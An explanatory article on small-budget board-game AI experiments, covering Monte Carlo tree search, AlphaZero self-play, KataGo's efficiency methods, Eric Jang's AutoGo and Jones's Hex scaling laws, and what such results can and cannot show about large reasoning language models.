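# Small-compute game-playing experiments as evidence about search and reasoning in large models

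## Go, tree search, self-play and reasoning models

In small-compute game-playing experiments, researchers train small neural networks to play board games such as Go, Hex and chess, on budgets of hundreds or thousands of dollars, and use the results to study how artificial systems search and improve. Much of the recent interest in them comes from people who care more about large language models, the networks trained on text that now work through mathematics and programming problems at length before they answer. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model twenty times with one setting changed each time, but doing this with a small game network takes a week. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of tokens. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained a network from scratch to perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board in a little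 under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

Games also suit experiments because their rules are exact, the winner is unambiguous, and a larger board makes the problem harder by a known amount. It is still unclear whether a finding from a small game network also holds for a large language model, which has no board, opponent or fixed list of legal moves. Judging this requires knowing how the game programs work. Nearly all of them descend from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

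### Why Go defeats exhaustive search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to hold more of the board at the end. The first player has 361 possible moves. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that a game between computers, which play on until the score is beyond dispute, lasts roughly 250 to 300 moves. The game tree is the set of all positions reachable from a given position, with moves as its branches. Taking 361 branches at each of 300 levels gives 361³⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁶⁷, lines of play. This is an overcount, because the board fills up and different orders of the same moves can lead to the same position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo,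 gives typical figures of 250 legal moves per position and 150 turns per game, or about 10³⁶⁰ lines of play. For chess, the figures are 35 moves and 80 turns, or about 10¹²³.

A computer could in principle find the best first move by labelling every finished game as a win or a loss and working backwards. The full game tree is too large for this in practice, so the computer has to search only part of it. It can reduce the depth of the search by stopping before the end of the game and estimating who is winning, or reduce the breadth by ignoring most of the legal moves.

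Chess programs limit how deep they search by using a hand-written evaluation function, a formula that scores a position from its pieces and their placement. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this pairing of search and evaluation from Alan Turing's proposal of 1952 to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. The approach worked poorly in Go because nobody could write a good formula for who is ahead in the middle of a game. The first real advance in Go came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the game tree one simulation at a time, towards moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. Early versions evaluated a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. Programs using this method got no further than strong amateur level.

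AlphaGo replaced most of the guesswork in tree search with two neural networks. A policy network gives a probability to each possible move, so the search can skip moves that almost no competent player would consider. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search can stop there. Silver and colleagues reported that one forward pass of the value network (a single run from input to output, with no search) came close to the accuracy of playing out games with AlphaGo's strongest policy network, using one fifteen-thousandth of the computation. Later programs merged the two into one network with two outputs, and in those programs "policy network" and "value network" refer to parts of that network.

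### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

The search starts from the current position, called the root, and runs hundreds or thousands of simulations. For each move in the tree, it stores how often it has gone through that move, the average value of what it found there, and the probability the policy network initially gave the move. Each simulation has four steps, described here in the form that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

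1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it comes to a position that the tree does not yet contain in full, a leaf.
2. Expansion. The program adds a branch for every legal move at the leaf. Each new branch starts with zero visits and takes its prior probability from the policy network.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates who is winning at the leaf. The same forward pass supplies the priors and the value, so a simulation costs one run of the network.
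4. Backup. The program walks back up to the root, adds one visit to every move on the path, and folds the new estimate into each move's average. Since a good position for Black is a bad one for White, the estimate changes sides at every level.

When evaluating a leaf, the original AlphaGo also played a fast game from that position to the end and averaged the outcome with the value network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero dropped the fast game, and Jang left it out of his version.

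The score in the selection step comes from a rule called PUCT. At a position s the program picks

argmax over a of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where a runs over the legal moves and "argmax" means the move for which the expression is largest. Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a. P(s,a) is the prior probability of the move from the policy network. N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s,a) counts those that continued with move a. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. *AlphaViT* (2024), a study of one program playing several games, keeps c fixed, and notes that the original AlphaZero let it rise slowly as the search went on.

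Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a position 16 times, so that √N(s) = 4. One move has an average value of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is a certain win, with a prior of 0.3 and 10 visits. Its score is 0.55 + 0.3 · 4/11, or 0.66. A second move has an average of only 0.40 and the same prior, but just one visit. It scores 0.40 + 0.3 · 4/2 = 1.00, so the search tries it next. Its bonus shrinks quickly with further visits. If its average stays at 0.40, and leaving the remaining moves aside, the search picks it three times in a row before the first move leads again by 0.67 to 0.66. If the second move's prior had been 0.003, its bonus would have been a hundred times smaller, and the search might never have reached it.

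When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits or, for variety, picks a move at random in proportion to visits. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because one overly high estimate can raise a move's average, but a move gets hundreds of visits only if its estimates stay high. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. This is a tiny fraction of the 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play, and the search works only because the two networks direct the simulations.

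### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaGo learned first from human games. AlphaGo Zero and its generalisation, AlphaZero, start from random weights and are given only the rules. All their training data comes from self-play, in which the program plays against itself or its earlier versions.

The program plays a game, using MCTS for both sides at every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, and once the game is over it adds who won. The network then trains on these records. Its policy output moves towards the visit shares, and its value output moves towards the actual result. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. For a position with visit shares π and final result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), a network that outputs move probabilities p and value v has the loss

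(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's own move probabilities match those of the search.

The network might give a move a probability of 0.10. If the search looks further ahead, finds that the move leads to good positions and makes 800 of its 1,600 visits there, the training target for that move becomes 0.50. After training, the network proposes the move immediately in similar positions, and the search can use its simulations on what comes after it. This is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the output of a stronger or slower system. Here, that system is the same network combined with search. Every position provides a target, including those from lost games.

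The first full run of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In each game it overtook a leading program within a day, though it used more than 5,000 tensor processing units, Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

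All this depends on the search playing better than the network alone, which isn't guaranteed. The search averages the value network's estimates. If the network wrongly rates the positions after a losing move at 0.70, PUCT visits that move more often, and the policy is then trained towards a blunder it might have avoided without search. More simulations help little until the tree reaches finished games, where the rules determine the true result.

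Jang gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast of how this can happen late in training. Programs save time by resigning games that look lost. If they nearly always resign, the recent training data contains almost no positions from the end of the game, and the value network gets worse at evaluating them. The bad estimates then spread from the leaves of the search tree up to the root. His remedy is to forbid resignation in about a tenth of the games. AlphaGo Zero had the same rule, which its designers used to measure how often the program resigned games it could have won.

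At the start of a tabula rasa run, the value network is untrained, so search results are nearly useless as training targets. The early games still provide winners to learn from. Positions near the end of a game are easy to score, so the value estimates become accurate there first, and later searches carry them back towards the middle game. Jang found that even 50,000 games of random moves on a small board are enough to train a fairly good value function, and he prefers to get that working before using any compute on search. He offers this as practical experience, not as a tested result. In the published AlphaGo Zero runs, Silver and colleagues saw steady progress without the collapses that earlier work on self-play had led people to expect.

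### Elo ratings

A Go program has no score of its own, only results against particular opponents. Researchers turn these into a single scale with the Elo system, which comes from tournament chess. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected share of games that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91, which is odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. (The AlphaGo Zero manuscript prints the formula with e in place of 10, which does not fit its own remark that 200 points mean a 75 per cent chance. Base 10 does.)

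Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating on this scale. In a tournament at five seconds per move, the full program reached 5,185 points, while the same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. By the rating formula, a gap that large means the bare network would win roughly one game in 210,000. The bare network was still close to the 3,144 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 with a search spread over 176 graphics processors. After training, one forward pass was nearly as strong as the older program's networks and search combined.

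Researchers estimate a one-in-210,000 chance of winning by chaining results through players of intermediate strength, rather than by playing the match. This works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by the margin the ratings imply. Jones calls this the Elo system's central limitation. Elo ratings are uninformative in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another. Ratings from self-play alone can also drift, so the AlphaGo Zero team included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, without which the ratings were unrealistically high. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the zero point is a convention. Jones sets it at perfect play, which a Hex program can reach on boards up to 9×9. Most studies have no such anchor, so a rating of 3,000 in one paper may not indicate the same strength as 3,000 in another.

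### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. It therefore has the form of a policy network in which the positions are unfinished texts and the moves are tokens. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early, widely known examples.

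Much of that training uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and the training step makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. A common refinement subtracts the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward. If two attempts in eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. If the model always solves a problem, every attempt counts as zero and the problem no longer contributes to training.

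Go players will recognise the arrangement, because a finished game scored by computer rules is a verifiable reward as well. The first AlphaGo had a training stage of just this kind. After learning from human games, its policy network played earlier versions of itself, and each move's probability went up after a win and down after a loss. Silver and colleagues give the change in the network's weights ρ at each move as proportional to

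z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where z is again +1 or −1, and p(a|s) is the probability of the move actually played. The method was no failure. The resulting network won over 80 per cent of its games against the one it started from. Without any search it also won 85 per cent against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The formula doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones in the same game, so all the moves of a won game are reinforced equally. Working out which of many steps caused a success or a failure is called the problem of credit assignment. A chain of reasoning can run to more than 100,000 tokens and be scored only at the end. AlphaGo Zero avoids the problem for its policy because the search supplies a separate target at every position. Language models mostly do without such a search. *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Dwarkesh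 Podcast's set of study cards on the Jang interview, says this is partly because a text has no short list of legal continuations and a half-finished argument is hard to score.

Go programs and reasoning models both use train-time compute, which goes into training, and test-time compute, which the trained system uses on one move or one answer. For a Go program, test-time compute is mainly the number of simulations, which the experimenter sets with a single parameter. A reasoning model uses test-time compute by writing more tokens, each of which requires another forward pass, or by producing several answers from which a vote or a checker selects one. Within a single chain, the model may try an approach, find a contradiction and go back, which resembles search except that no outside program keeps a tree with visit counts and averages. Any weighing of alternatives happens in the written text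 and inside the network, and the model learns to do it only because chains that contain it end in correct answers more often.

### What can transfer from a game to a large model

People who cite a game experiment in an argument about language models may be making any of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim concerns a qualitative pattern, such as "play improves smoothly as compute grows". Jones found no sudden jumps in the strength of Hex networks, which might have marked the moment when a network learned some key idea. He added that this might be specific to Hex, with its simple rules. Such a pattern is easy to look for in a large model, but it can easily appear by coincidence, since many things improve with compute for unrelated reasons.

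A claim about the shape of a curve needs more evidence. In Jones's runs, each network's strength followed an S-shape as training compute increased, staying flat at random play, then climbing, then levelling off. Checking for the same shape elsewhere takes measurements at many scales, and even if the curves match, the systems may have little in common. For example, the best Hex networks level off because perfect play can't be improved on, and exam scores level off because they can't exceed full marks.

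Numerical results are the least likely of the four kinds of result to carry over to language models, and also the most tempting to quote. In the range where more compute still improved play, a Hex network gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9. That regularity is impressive, but it was found within one game, and Elo points don't convert directly into percentage points on a mathematics test. Even within Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grows by about 500 points with each step in board size, so the same gain covers a smaller share of the gap on a larger board.

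Finally, a method can carry over to a new setting even when none of the numbers do. AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost all its settings unchanged, to master chess, shogi and Go, but they had to train a separate network for each game. Jones's method may also carry over. He fitted a simple formula to results from small Hex boards and used it to predict results on larger ones. The same approach could work for small and large language models, even if the slope and shape of the curve were quite different from those in Hex. The only real test of a method is to run it in the new setting, and for large models that means doing the expensive runs that the small experiments were meant to avoid.

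## Running a Go experiment on a small budget

Self-play uses most of the compute in an AlphaZero-style experiment. A 300-move game with 800 simulations per move needs 240,000 forward passes, but gives the value network only one win or loss to learn from. On a budget of a few thousand dollars, a researcher has to use less compute per game, learn more from each game, or start from something better than random weights.

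The easiest way to reduce compute is to use a smaller board. In *Dispatch from the trenches*, the blogger hyu2000 reports completing five or six rounds of self-play a night on one machine with a 5×5 board, but only one with a 9×9 board. Most of the papers hyu2000 had read suggested at least 100 rounds, which would have taken over three months on 9×9. But the 5×5 board was a poor substitute because it is about the size of one corner of a full board, and players on it don't have to balance holding territory against building influence.

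Free software provides much of the rest. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's collection of games and learning algorithms, includes Go, Hex and chess. Simulators such as Pgx run thousands of games at once on the graphics card. Jang started with OpenSpiel but later had a coding model write a faster engine. In the unedited transcript of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he explains that it is hard to run someone else's engine in many threads inside one's own tree search.

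### What strong Go programs have cost

Jang has tallied the computing time behind four Go programs. They include AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol; KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street; and Jang's own program, AutoGo.

| Program | Year | GPU or TPU hours | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 40,000 | Human games |
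| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 464,000 | Random weights |
| KataGo | 2020 | 12,000 | Random weights |
| AutoGo | 2026 | 3,000 (preliminary) | Playable version trained against KataGo |

The rows are not directly comparable. An hour on one of Google's chips in 2017 is a different amount of computation from an hour on a 2026 graphics card, and the four programs were trained to different strengths. AutoGo also had the help of a strong open-source opponent, which AlphaGo Zero could not have had. A fair total for AutoGo would include some of KataGo's 12,000 hours. Jang himself says that being first always takes much more computation than catching up, because the first team is trying to get the system to work at all.

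Jang credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in computation. That figure may come from his own table, in which AlphaGo Zero's hours are 39 times KataGo's. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, claims a 50-fold reduction relative to ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF used 2,000 V100 graphics cards for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it with about 27 V100s in 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the gain over ELF at "several orders of magnitude", which is more than Wu claims.

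### How KataGo saves computation

KataGo began training with a small network of 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels (a channel is one number computed at every point of the board). Wu switched to larger networks after 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days, ending at 20 blocks and 256 channels. By his rough formula, the compute needed for a forward pass is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so the first network needs about one twenty-fourth as much per pass as the last. While one network plays, the next larger one trains on the same games and replaces it once its average error is as low.

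The second network finished training at 1.75 days, after less than a tenth of the run's total GPU-hours, and played like a strong professional. The last 11.5 days added about 400 Elo points. An experimenter who only needs a competent player can stop very early. Wu reports that several people have used his code to go from random play to strong or top amateur level in days on a single graphics card.

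Wu next saves compute by varying the number of simulations per move. A value network learns from game results, so it benefits from many quick games, but a policy network learns from the search, and a short search seldom produces move probabilities different enough from the network's own to teach it anything. AlphaZero used 800 simulations at every move. Wu runs a full search of 600 on a random quarter of the moves and a quick search of 100 on the others, and trains only on the positions with a full search. (He later raised the numbers to 1,000 and 200.) At a constant 600 per move, 9,000 simulations cover 15 moves. Under Wu's scheme they cover 40, of which 10 get a full search, so he gets a third fewer policy targets but 2.7 times as many finished games.

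A further change concerns exploration. AlphaZero-style programs add random noise to the move probabilities at the root, so that the search sometimes tries a move the network would dismiss. In informal tests, Wu found that even a good move of this kind could look bad on its first evaluation, after which the search ignored it. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move it has tried at least

√(2 · P · N)

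simulations, where P is the move's prior with the noise included and N is the number of simulations so far. A move with a prior of 0.01 gets at least three or four visits out of 600. Most such moves really are bad, and nobody wants the policy network to learn them, so KataGo subtracts the forced visits again before it uses the visit counts as a training target. The subtraction stops where ordinary PUCT would have chosen the visits anyway, so a move that turned out well keeps them.

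Wu also added "global pooling" to KataGo's network. Each convolutional layer combines values from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross a 19×19 board. Global pooling, used at two or three places in the network, takes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board and feeds the result back to every point. This matters in Go because of *ko*, a rule against immediate recapture that makes players look for threats on the far side of the board.

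Finally, besides the move and the winner, KataGo's network is trained to predict the opponent's reply, the final score, and who will own each point of the board at the end. Predicting ownership helps with credit assignment. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction is wrong at exactly those points. Wu generalizes that if an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, training the network to predict those events will probably help.

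To measure the effect of each change, he repeated about the first two days of training, removing a different change each time.

| Removed from KataGo | Elo reached | Extra training time to reach that Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00× |
| Full and quick searches | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Forced visits and their subtraction | 1,276 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× |
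| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55× |

The factors multiply to about 9.1. The four methods that would work in other games account for 3.6 of this, and the two that depend on Go for 2.6. The headline saving is 50-fold, so the ablations leave a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is an underestimate, because the benefit of several methods was still growing when the short runs ended, and he attributes part of the remainder to infrastructure and implementation. He did not remove the growing network, so its share is unknown. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the savings are independent, and he did not test this by training a version with all the methods removed.

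Ordinary debugging also mattered. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that after "major bugfixes and minor optimizations" KataGo's second run surpassed its earlier one-week run in just over three days, on slightly less hardware. Tables of methods omit this saving, but it is larger than any single one that Wu measured.

His results have some outside support. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes Go-Exploit, a variant of AlphaZero that changes the positions from which self-play games start. The paper also tests Go-Exploit with three of KataGo's methods added. Mixing full and quick searches improved learning, as did forced visits with subtraction. The paper describes this evidence as "not definitive", which is fair for a small test.

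### AutoGo

Jang wanted to know how many of these methods a researcher still needs, six years on, with faster graphics cards and coding models to write the software. Prime Intellect, a computing company, donated about $10,000 for the project. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent roughly $4,000 on exploratory experiments and $3,000 on the final run, and kept some of the rest to serve the finished program to the public. The exploratory experiments cost more than the final run, so a paper that gives only the price of its final run can leave out much of the total cost.

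Jang's *AutoGo*, the project's public code and documentation, outlines a cluster of four machines with workstation graphics cards. One machine both trains the network and plays games, and the other three only play. Large projects usually train and play at the same time, but Jang advises starting with the machines taking turns: they play a batch of games, stop, train on it and play again. This leaves some hardware idle but makes instability in training much easier to trace to its source. He also wasted a lot of time on software for managing distributed jobs, and ended up sending simple commands to each machine.

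The network is an ordinary convolutional one. He tried hard to get better results from transformers, the architecture behind language models, hoping they would make many of KataGo's refinements unnecessary. So far they haven't beaten convolutional networks at this budget. Transformers can relate distant parts of the board from the first layer, but they need more data to learn the local patterns that a convolutional network is built to pick up.

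The largest saving came from not training from scratch. Jang recommends training first on games by human experts or an existing program, because this produces a strong player quickly and exposes errors in the rules engine before search is added. For the version of AutoGo that the public can play, he then used best-response training against KataGo, in which the opponent stays fixed and the learner is rewarded for beating it. When he recorded the interview, he was still checking whether he could train a comparable program from random weights. The AutoGo website describes the network as "trained from self-play", which seems inconsistent with his account. Until the run from scratch is complete, AutoGo is evidence about how cheaply one can catch up with a strong program, but provides little evidence about the cost of learning Go from nothing.

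For a run from scratch, Jang mainly recommends training the value network on a 9×9 board first. Convolutional filters work on a board of any size, and he found that what the network learns about judging positions on 9×9 carries over well to 19×19. AlphaGo Zero took about 30 hours to catch up with a network trained on human games, and Jang thinks starting on a small board could save much of that time.

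KataGo also trained on mixed board sizes, with between 50 and 62.5 per cent of its games on boards smaller than 19×19. Wu did this so that one network could play on any size, and expected it to have little effect on the speed of learning. This is compatible with Jang's view, since Jang is talking about the start of training, when the value network is still untrained, and Wu about a whole run. Neither published a comparison of training with and without the small boards.

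Jang lists more things that he could do without. The choice of architecture made little difference, as did whether he fixed the number of simulations or increased it. He didn't need to play and train simultaneously, and with a strong enough start, he didn't need KataGo's additional prediction targets either. He calls these preliminary impressions from his own experiments, not peer-reviewed claims.

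Jang says that a program trained against KataGo needs none of KataGo's methods. That is plausible, but those methods helped make KataGo a useful opponent. Wu's ablations tested learning from random weights, where the ownership and score targets helped most. A program trained against a strong opponent can skip steps that the opponent needed, so Jang's result doesn't contradict Wu's. They may also be discussing different things when they write about the number of simulations, since Jang speaks of varying it between games and Wu's method varies it from move to move within a game.

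Jang's more general explanation for why such methods lose their value is that many of them speed up learning in overlapping ways. Their benefits therefore don't fully add up, and may add up even less on faster hardware. If he is right, the factors in Wu's table describe KataGo on 2019 hardware and may not hold for a program built today.

### Coding agents as experimenters

Jang did much of the work with Claude, Anthropic's language model, mostly Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The AutoGo code includes two sets of instructions for Claude. With the first, Claude tries whatever code changes it can think of to improve a metric, such as prediction error or moves per second. With the second, the user provides a question and describes the plot that would answer it, and Claude writes the code, runs the experiment, draws the plot and suggests an explanation.

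Both worked well. Older automatic tuning could only search settings that a person had listed, such as learning rates and layer counts. Claude could notice that the gradients in one layer were too small and rewrite that layer, or invent a new way to vary the training data. Jang also had Claude step through the training loop by hand and comment after each round, which caught unstable runs early.

Claude was much worse at deciding what to try next. Jang keeps his experiments in a tree, where each result leads to follow-up experiments, and he found that Claude would keep working on a branch that was making no progress. One such branch involved picking random positions from old games and running a fresh search on each, which keeps the graphics cards busier than playing whole games. It worked moderately well, but he judged it too complicated to publish. Jang usually had to be the one to decide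 when to abandon a line of work. With many of the infrastructure bugs, Claude could track down the cause only after he had asked the right question.

Early on, for example, he was trying to fit scaling curves, which relate a program's performance to its size or computation, while there was still a fault in how the search labelled positions. Bad data can still yield a smooth curve. An agent told to produce the curve will do so, and the plot won't show that the labels are wrong.

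These are one researcher's impressions, and he did not repeat the work unaided for comparison. He thought the stronger models then coming out might overcome these weaknesses, so the list describes the first half of 2026 and could soon be out of date.

### Eighty wins in 104 games

On 6 April 2026, AutoGo played 104 games on the full board against a recent KataGo release. It won 42 of 55 as Black and 38 of 49 as White, 80 in all, or 77 per cent. With a share of wins p in n games, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

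p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 0.77 ± 0.08, or 69 to 85 per cent. In Elo terms AutoGo's lead was about 210 points, with a range from 140 to 300. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the result. Halving the interval would take four times as many games.

The formula assumes that the games are independent. Two programs that always choose their top-ranked move can play nearly the same game again and again, and then 104 games provide much less information than 104 independent ones would. When Wu tested KataGo against ELF, he made both programs choose their moves with some randomness for the first 20 turns. He ran three matches of 400 games, one with equal simulations and two with equal thinking time, because a program with a slow network looks better when simulations are equal than when thinking time is. KataGo won between 60 and 64 per cent of the games in each match.

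Another difficulty is that AutoGo was both trained to beat KataGo and tested against it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang points out that a player who knows an opponent's habits can do better against that opponent than a perfectly balanced player would. Such a player may still be weaker against everyone else. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs that beat KataGo this way. Wu based his own ratings on about 21,000 games against ELF and dozens of versions of Leela Zero, another open-source program. KataGo had learned only from games against itself, so it could not have specialised in beating them.

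Go programs generally train under Tromp–Taylor scoring rules, which a computer can apply without judgement. Every stone on the board counts for its owner, and an empty area counts for a player if it touches only that player's stones. Human players first agree on which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them before scoring.

Suppose Black has surrounded nine points that contain five dead white stones. Human players would give Black all nine. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, if both players pass immediately, White gets five points for the stones, and nobody gets the four empty points because they touch both colours. The margin shifts by 14 points, almost double the 7.5 that White typically receives for moving second. To avoid this, Black has to play on and capture the stones. A position like this caused a bug in Jang's code. KataGo trained under modified rules that don't require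 a player to capture stones inside provably safe territory.

In AutoGo's documentation, Jang reports a 77 per cent win rate for his best model but does not name the scoring rules used in the match. The AutoGo website, where the public can play against the program, scores finished games by Chinese rules, with dead stones removed. The same final position can have different winners under different scoring rules, so a win under one set of rules is weaker evidence of good play under another.

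The 69-to-85 interval accounts for sampling error but not for the validity of the test. Ten thousand games would have narrowed it to less than one percentage point on either side, but AutoGo would still have been facing the opponent it had trained against. Testing with a second scoring rule and a few unfamiliar opponents would have taken far less compute and revealed more.

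## Predicting larger boards and larger models from small ones

AutoGo's 80 wins measure its strength against one opponent, and nobody knows how far either program is from perfect Go. On small Hex boards, a program called MoHex plays perfectly, so researchers can measure how far a network is from perfect play. Jones used Hex to test whether results on small boards predict how much compute a larger board will need.

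### The Hex experiment

Jones trained about 200 networks on seven board sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved each network up to 21 times during training, which gave him 2,800 snapshots. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours on rented consumer graphics cards.

Hex's simple rules reduced the compute needed. Jones could run both the game and the tree search on the graphics card, with about 32,000 games in progress at once. He used 64 simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. A network with two layers of 512 neurons, or about 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was enough for perfect play on a 9×9 board, whereas the Go program ELF OpenGo has a network with roughly 20 million.

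To rate the snapshots, he had each one play 1,024 games against every other on the same board, half as each colour, for a total of about 700 million games. The best networks then played MoHex and broke even, which tied all the ratings to perfect play, the zero point of his scale.

### The cost of perfect play

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot had reached. He calls the resulting curve the compute frontier. On every board it has the same S-shape as the individual runs, with a nearly straight climb against the logarithm of compute. He fitted all seven boards together with only five numbers. If b is the board size and C is training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), the fit is

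random play: Elo = 570 − 270 · b

climb: Elo = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400

and the predicted rating is the higher of the two, capped at zero. The 510 is the gain from ten times as much compute, on any board. Setting the second line to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

log₁₀ C = (4,400 + 430 · b) / 510

The base-10 logarithm of the compute is 11.2 for a 3×3 board and 16.2 for a 9×9 board, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Increasing the board's side length by one adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the logarithm, which multiplies the compute by about seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by more than 100,000.

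Jones also writes that with each step in board size, the compute needed to improve on random play rises fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points, but this fit gives about twofold and 270 points. The 270 must be closer, because Jones puts the whole gap on a 9×9 board at about 2,000 points, and six steps of 500 would make 3,000. Neither error affects the slope or the sevenfold rise.

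Jones also worried that the frontiers might be a product of the Elo system's assumption of transitivity, so he rated every snapshot again using only its games against one top network. The frontiers had the same shape but were noisier, with a slope of 600 instead of 510. On this second fit, the compute needed for perfect play rises almost tenfold with each step in board size, instead of sevenfold. The difference hardly matters for the next board, but it compounds. Going from 9×9 to 13×13 would take about 2,400 times as much compute on the first fit and 8,600 times on the second. Games against MoHex couldn't show which is right, because MoHex doesn't play perfectly on boards that large.

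### Predicting boards left out of the fit

Jones then fitted the formula to only the smaller boards and compared its predictions with his measurements on the larger ones. The predictions were good even from a few small boards, and the error shrank roughly exponentially as he added more. This works because each increase in board size shifts the rising part of the curve to the right by a constant amount without changing its slope, so a few boards are enough to estimate the slope and the shift and predict the curves for the rest.

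Perfect play on 9×9 takes about 350 times as much compute as on 6×6, so a researcher who stopped at 6×6 could have estimated the compute needed for 9×9 while using a fraction of a per cent of it. However, Jones tried several formulas before he settled on this one, and he doesn't report setting the larger boards aside while he chose. A forecast made before anyone had trained on 9×9 would have been stronger evidence. He also kept the algorithm and most of its settings the same throughout, so the result is only about making one game larger.

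Jones offers a speculative explanation for the slope. By his rough figure, a network with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. He suggests that training may give a Hex network a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that whoever has the better strategy wins. He treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. Even in Hex the match is only approximate, because a slope of 510 implies that the network with twice the compute wins 71 per cent of the time, and the toy game implies a slope of only 400.

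### Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) looked for similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. Connect Four players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. Pentago players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. The games differ a lot in structure, since a Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from and a Pentago player has up to 288.

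Their analysis starts by rewriting the Elo formula in terms of each player's strength γ, where A beats B with probability γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)). A player's Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute C, strength rises as a power of compute, γ ∝ C^α, where α is the Elo slope divided by 400. Jones's Hex networks have an α of about 1.3, and his toy game has an α of exactly 1.

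The experiments used networks with layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, with six training runs for each setting. They also included Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against number of parameters | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

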